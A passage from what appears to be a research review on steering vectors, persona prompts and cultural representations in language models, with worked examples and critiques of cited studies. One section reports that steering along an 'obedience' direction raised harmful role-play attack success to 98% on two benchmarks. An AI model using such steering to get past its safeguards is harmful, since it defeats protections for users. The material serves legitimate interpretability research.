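h′ = h − (h · u)u

For example, if h = (4, 3) and u = (1, 0), deleting the component of h along u gives h′ = (0, 3). If the prompt works through u, this deletion should remove the prompt's effect but change the model's answers without a persona very little. Deleting a random direction would be the control. Veselovsky and colleagues subtracted their vectors, which made answers more American, but they apparently did this only on questions without an explicit cue. Arif and colleagues blocked attention to a misleading sentence, which cut off the prompt itself and didn't test any particular direction.

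The closest experiment is in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto et al., 2026), which identified neurons that support cultural understanding, fewer than 1% of the total. Suppressing them lowered scores on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% and left general language tasks largely unaffected. The models therefore use these neurons for cultural tasks, but the result doesn't show whether persona prompts work through them. If some of the neurons help recall facts about Turkish food, for example, suppressing them would hurt the answers however the experimenter had indicated Turkey. A test of persona prompts would have to show that suppressing the neurons removes the difference between answers given with and without the prompt.

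### What averaging takes out of a prompt

A vector can come straight from persona prompts and still do less than the prompts do. Let h(x) be the residual stream for question x at some layer, and h(p, x) the residual stream for the same question after persona prompt p. The prompt shifts the activation by

Δ(x) = h(p, x) − h(x)

The shift Δ(x) depends on the question x. The steering vector is the average of Δ(x) over many questions, so the model receives the same vector for every question.

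Take an invented country whose people are devout but relaxed about divorce. Suppose the second number in the activation is the log-odds of the traditional answer, and that it starts at 0 for both questions:

| Question about | Shift from the prompt | Traditional answer with the prompt | Shift from the vector (α = 1) | Traditional answer with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| God | (2, 3) | 95% | (2, 1) | 73% |
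| Divorce | (2, −1) | 27% | (2, 1) | 73% |

The first number shifts by the same amount for both questions, so averaging leaves that shift unchanged. The shifts in the second number partly cancel. The vector therefore supplies only a third of the shift needed for the question about God, and it shifts the question about divorce in the wrong direction. Changing α doesn't help, because every positive value makes both answers more traditional. With α = 0.45, the model gives the traditional answer 61% of the time on both questions. This equals the prompt's average over the two, so an experimenter who tuned α to a country's average position would count it as a perfect match.

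A researcher can calculate how much the averaging loses. The mean squared length of the shifts is the squared length of their average plus the spread around it:

mean |Δ(x)|² = |v|² + mean |Δ(x) − v|²

In the example, the total of 9 splits into 5 and 4, and the vector keeps the 5, or about 56%. Arif and colleagues recorded activations with and without a country's name for 75 countries, so they could compute this share for each one. A low share would be a reason not to use a single vector for that country.

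This explanation fits some known failures of steering. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which vectors made from differences of averages moved behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. In the paper's own experiments, such vectors pointed the wrong way at most layers on three of four tasks. The paper attributes most of these failures to a small fraction of directions in activation space, a different explanation from averaging. Both explanations could be right, but neither has support from cultural data yet.

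The average still carries some cultural information, since a vector made only from first names also improved Gemma's answers about cities and customs. But the vector is also more limited than a prompt in where and when it acts. Veselovsky and colleagues added it at one layer and only while the model generated new tokens, whereas a persona prompt is available at every layer and can also affect how the model processes the question. When a question contains a word such as "drink", the model can use the prompt to bring in what it associates with Turkey and alcohol, which a fixed vector doesn't allow. CultureSteer, the method by Dai and colleagues, avoids part of this problem because its learned matrix makes the adjustment depend on the input.

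### Values a model expresses unasked and values it expresses on request

The closest direct test of the two routes concerns personal values rather than nationalities. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares how Qwen2.5 (in two sizes) and Llama-3.1-8B express a value by default with how they express it when prompted to. It uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include achievement, security and benevolence.

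The researchers had the model answer 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations without a system prompt. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into those that expressed a given value and those that didn't, and human annotators agreed with its decisions about 92% of the time. The researchers then averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each answer. The intrinsic vector is the mean for answers that expressed the value minus the mean for those that didn't. To get the prompted vector, they repeated the procedure with a system prompt that told the model to hold the value, drawn at random from 500 versions.

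The two vectors for a value had a positive cosine similarity at every layer, so they overlap. To find out what the overlap does, the researchers removed from each vector the part that pointed along the other. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with the full vectors and with the remainders. The table shows the average rise in the score for the target value, over ten values and five languages:

| Vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) |
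|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | 1.62 | 0.52 |

The prompted vector steered better, but mostly on the questionnaire. When the model answered in its own words, the difference was small, and in Chinese and Korean the intrinsic vector did slightly better. With the overlap between the two vectors removed, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect on the questionnaire and the intrinsic vector kept only 27%, but in free answers both kept about half. The prompted vector's advantage may therefore have more to do with choosing an option on request than with the value itself.

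The vectors' lengths may also explain some of the difference. The researchers used a steering strength of 4 for Qwen2.5-7B and, judging by their formula, didn't first scale the two vectors to the same length. If the prompted vector was longer, it shifted the activations more at the same strength.

The neurons showed a similar mixture. Some write to the residual stream along the direction that the two vectors share, and others along the direction in which the vectors differ. Amplifying either group made the model express the value more, but the first group had the larger effect.

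Answers were also more varied under intrinsic steering, with 65.4% of three-word sequences distinct, compared with 61.9% under prompted steering. Without the overlap, the figures were 71.3% and 34.3%. For the value of achievement, frequent words included "work" and "project" under intrinsic steering, and "achievement" and "goals" under prompted steering. Answers that repeat the name of a value read as if the model had been told to express it, just as the story with a kite decorated with Horus read as if the model had been asked for something Egyptian.

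This complicates the finding by Veselovsky and colleagues that steering preserves variety. Their vectors came from prompts that named a country, so they could have inherited some of the prompts' repetitiveness. Han, Lim and colleagues compared two vectors rather than a vector and a prompt, so their result doesn't show how much of the repetitiveness a vector inherits.

### A direction for doing as told

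Han, Lim and colleagues also subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted vector for each of the ten values. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476, and their mean accounted for 48% to 68% of their variance. The prompted vectors therefore contained a component that depended little on which value the prompt named.

One study tested what the mean-difference direction represents by steering along it while the prompt told the model either to hold a value or not to hold it. Steering strengthened the value when the prompt told the model to hold it and weakened the value when the prompt told it not to. A direction that represented values in general would have strengthened the value both times, so this one appears to make the model comply with its instructions. Steering along it also made the model more likely to play harmful roles, with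 attacks succeeding up to 98% of the time on two benchmarks.

How the researchers made the vectors may explain part of this. In the second run, the model seems to have been given the prompt for both groups of answers, those that expressed the value and those that didn't. The groups would then differ in whether the model followed the prompt, as well as in whether they expressed the value.

A vector made from "You are a person from Mexico" could have a similar component that strengthens obedience to the prompt, even though it is made by comparing answers with and without the instruction. That component would be useless without the prompt, because there would be no instruction to follow. Hybrid steering restores the instruction, so the component could make the model play its role more strictly. Dang and colleagues' second hybrid would be a good case to check for this effect, because they seem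 to have made its vectors with the persona in place. Another test would be to add the vector to a prompt such as "Do not answer like a person from Mexico". If the answers became less Mexican, the vector would mainly strengthen obedience.

The same idea might help explain why Veselovsky and colleagues improved answers for one country by using the average of four other countries' vectors. A direction that makes the model give more weight to whatever cue it has, including the prompt's language, would have that effect, though nobody has tested this.

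These findings about values may not hold for countries. A value such as "achievement" can be defined in one sentence of the prompt, while a nationality covers food, first names, institutions and attitudes. The shift that the prompt causes in the activations may therefore vary more from question to question for a country than for a single value, and a vector that averages those shifts would then capture less of the prompt's effect.

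### Where signs of a country appear

Khanuja and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2-9B's activations contain information about countries. They removed the country names from their cultural statements and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the country from the residual stream. The probe scored 53.2% on macro-F1, compared with about 4.5% for guessing. Macro-F1 combines how often the predictions for each country were right with how many of that country's statements the probe identified, averaged over the 22 countries. A perfect score was not possible because statements such as "tea is popular" fit many countries and some of the labels overlap.

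The score was above 30% at every layer and improved in later ones. Answers typical of a country appear later still. To see which answer the model would give if it stopped at a given layer, Resck and colleagues passed the residual stream from each layer to the part of the model that chooses the next word, which normally runs after the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, answers typical of the country associated with the prompt's language became much more common in the later layers. This increase coincided with a jump in consistency around layers 22 to 25 of 32.

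They fitted a line to each country's share of answers across the layers, separately for each language, to rule out a general rise in answers from some countries. The share rose fastest in the associated language for every country except Algeria, or seven of the eight. The pattern was weaker in Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-27B, where the associated language was among the top two in six of eight cases.

The early probe results and the late answers are compatible because a layer can contain enough information to recognise a Thai custom before the model has turned it into an answer. The late increase also partly reflects the method, which can miss an answer that an earlier layer stores in a different form.

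*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) compared two steering vectors in Gemma 3 12B. The English vector was the average difference in activations between exam questions in English and the same questions in another language. The local vector was the difference in activations between BLEnD questions with and without the country named. The vectors were closely aligned in shallow layers and nearly perpendicular in deeper ones. The English vector helped most with exam questions at layer 20 of 48, and the local vector helped most with BLEnD at layer 28.

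Two unrelated vectors would be expected to be nearly perpendicular, so the alignment in shallow layers is the more surprising result. By layer 28, an experimenter can push the model towards local answers with little movement along the English direction. Han, Agrawal and Briakou used this to apply both vectors at once, each at its best layer, which improved both exam scores and cultural scores. The experiment separates the use of English from identifying which country a question is about. It doesn't compare American culture with local culture, or a prompt with a vector.

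The depths in these studies are reasonably consistent. Layer 28 of 48 is about 58% of the way through the model, and Veselovsky and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B's stories at about 60%. In Llama, country-typical answers became common at about 70% to 80%. A vector may work best shortly before the layers where the answer forms, though comparisons of depth across models are only suggestive.

### Features that countries share

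Steering directions for different countries share some features. Khanuja and colleagues looked up automatically generated descriptions of the sparse features they had used for steering. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared a feature for olives and olive oil, and a feature for tea was active for 18 of the 22 countries. China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand shared several features, many of which were mainly about China. Other features were specific to one country, such as one for Indian cuisine and institutions. Early layers mostly contained features for words such as "Indian", while later layers had features for food, government and geopolitics.

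Steering towards Japan also made Gemma's answers more similar to the South Korean and Chinese prototypes. Yamamoto et al. similarly report that neurons specific to one culture also supported knowledge of related cultures. Such overlap could explain why the Turkish vector led Gemma to describe a Levantine dance and a Syrian dish. A vector may specify only the region, whereas a prompt can name the exact country.

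Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, measured the overlap between countries in Llama-3.1-8B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The model first answered a question, such as where Greeks like to holiday within Greece. The researchers added up the activations for the nouns and verbs in its answer and pasted the result into a second prompt, which asked for a list of cultural items. They discarded the items that were least related to the question. When the answer was the Greek island of Zakynthos, the remaining items included Crete and Athens, but also Istanbul.

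They then calculated how much of what is distinctive about one country also appears for another. If g is the number of times an item appears for a country and E is the number expected if the item had no link to any country, the item's distinctiveness is

χ = max(0, g − E)² / E

The cultural flattening score from country A to country B is the sum of A's χ values for all items that are also distinctive of B. Suppose three countries have equally long lists, and "baklava" appears 33 times for Turkey, 24 times for Greece and three times for the United States. The expected count is 20 for each, so χ is 8.45 for Turkey, 0.8 for Greece and 0 for the United States. The item adds 8.45 to the score from Turkey to Greece and 0.8 to the score from Greece to Turkey.

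Yu and colleagues conclude from these scores and the models' attention patterns that the models blur cultures together and favour Western ones. They also found less of this bias for cultures with few written sources, probably because the models contain little information about them. The scoring method may contribute to that result. The score is a sum, so a country with few items on its list can score low even if the model blurs it with others.

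### Readable signals and used signals

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information that the probe reads. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for Turkish topics and 0 for all others, while the model's answer depends only on the second number. A probe that reads the first number will identify Turkish topics every time, but adding to that number won't change any answer. A persona prompt could still change the answer by changing the second number.

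The method by Yu and colleagues has a related weakness, because the model runs again to produce the list. Given the activation for Zakynthos, it can name Crete simply because both are Greek islands, whether or not Crete played any part in the original answer.

The gap between having information and using it also appears in behaviour, as in GPT-4o's answers about pumpkins. Two more recent papers describe such a gap in their titles: *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) and *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026). The second traces knowledge of mythology in 18 open models.

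Steering is better evidence than a probe because it shows that shifting the model's activations along a direction can change its output. But strong steering might work through a mechanism that the model never uses when it processes a persona prompt. Resck and colleagues recommend causal activation patching, in which an experimenter copies activations from one run of the model into another and checks what changes.

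Patching could also test the explanation based on averages. An experimenter would record the exact shift Δ(x) that "You are a person from Mexico" causes for one question, then add it to the same question without the prompt, at the same layer and position where the steering vector is added. If the exact shift reproduces the prompt's full effect and the average shift doesn't, averaging loses part of the effect. If the exact shift also falls short, the prompt must be working partly through other layers or positions. The test should use middle layers, because activations near the end of the model already contain the answer, and copying them would trivially reproduce the prompt's effect.

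### Whether value vectors fit together

A vector might make the right answers on a test more likely without representing anything like a value. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Steering Geometry* by checking whether vectors for different values are related as psychological theory predicts. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. They used a version with 20 values spaced 18° apart. The vectors for two values k steps apart should then have a similarity of cos(18° × k), which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

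They built a vector for each value from pairs of answers, one that expressed the value and one that was neutral. Then they subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each, calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, and correlated the results with the theory. The rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B were:

| Method | How it finds or applies the direction | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
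|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| CAA | difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SAS | difference in sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| SphericalSteer | rotates the activation and keeps its length | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | moves the activation in several small steps | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| OPT | training on the wanted answers | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| BiPO | training on preferred and rejected answers | 0.12 | −0.01 |
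| COLD-Steer | approximates one training step | 0.03 | −0.06 |

The methods that compare activations recovered part of the circle and those that optimise the output didn't, though both groups were about equally good at making the model choose answers that fit the target value. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the trained vectors may rely on shortcuts. They found the same division when they tested Llama-3.1-8B, when they paraphrased all the questions and answers, and when they used a different theory of moral values.

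When the researchers steered towards one value and tested the others, the vectors that fitted the circle better tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. Trained vectors changed the other values less predictably. Each value seems to have had only about 20 test questions, so the individual effects must be noisy.

"Shortcut" may be too strong a word for what the trained vectors do. Many different vectors can make the same answer more likely, and training stops at one of them. The vectors for benevolence and universalism therefore need not resemble each other, even if both work by legitimate means. The p-values, as low as about 10⁻¹³, also overstate the certainty, because they seem to treat the 190 pairs as independent although the pairs come from only 20 vectors. A correlation of 0.51 also leaves most of the variation in similarity unexplained.

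The drop after instruction tuning matters for cultural steering because most steering experiments on national culture use instruction-tuned models. The correlation fell by about half for the difference of averages, the method Dang and colleagues used. *YaPO* trains its vectors nearly the same way as BiPO, which showed no reliable relation to the circle. But *YaPO* trains sparse features, which did best in this comparison, so its vectors may or may not be related to the circle.

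Dang and colleagues count entanglement, or movement on the untargeted axis, as a side effect, whereas Abootorabi and colleagues want related values to move together. Both can be right, depending on how closely the values are linked among people. Dang and colleagues found a stronger link between the axes than exists among people, so at least part of the movement is a fault.

Neither study compares vectors with prompts, but Han, Lim and colleagues found the direction common to the intrinsic and prompted vectors for each of their ten values. When they plotted these directions in two dimensions, which captured 72.5% of the variance, the values clustered roughly as Schwartz's circle predicts. The directions in which the two vectors differed showed no such structure. The part shared by a prompt and a prompt-free vector may therefore represent the value itself, and the rest may reflect wording and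 instruction-following.

Researchers could make the same comparison for countries by recording the average shift from a persona prompt for each of the 22 countries in the study by Khanuja and colleagues. They could compare the similarities between those shifts with the similarities between the Cultural Embeddings, then check both sets against the countries' distances on the cultural map. If the prompts placed Japan and Germany where the map does, but the Cultural Embeddings only grouped Japan with its neighbours, the two methods would be representing countries differently.
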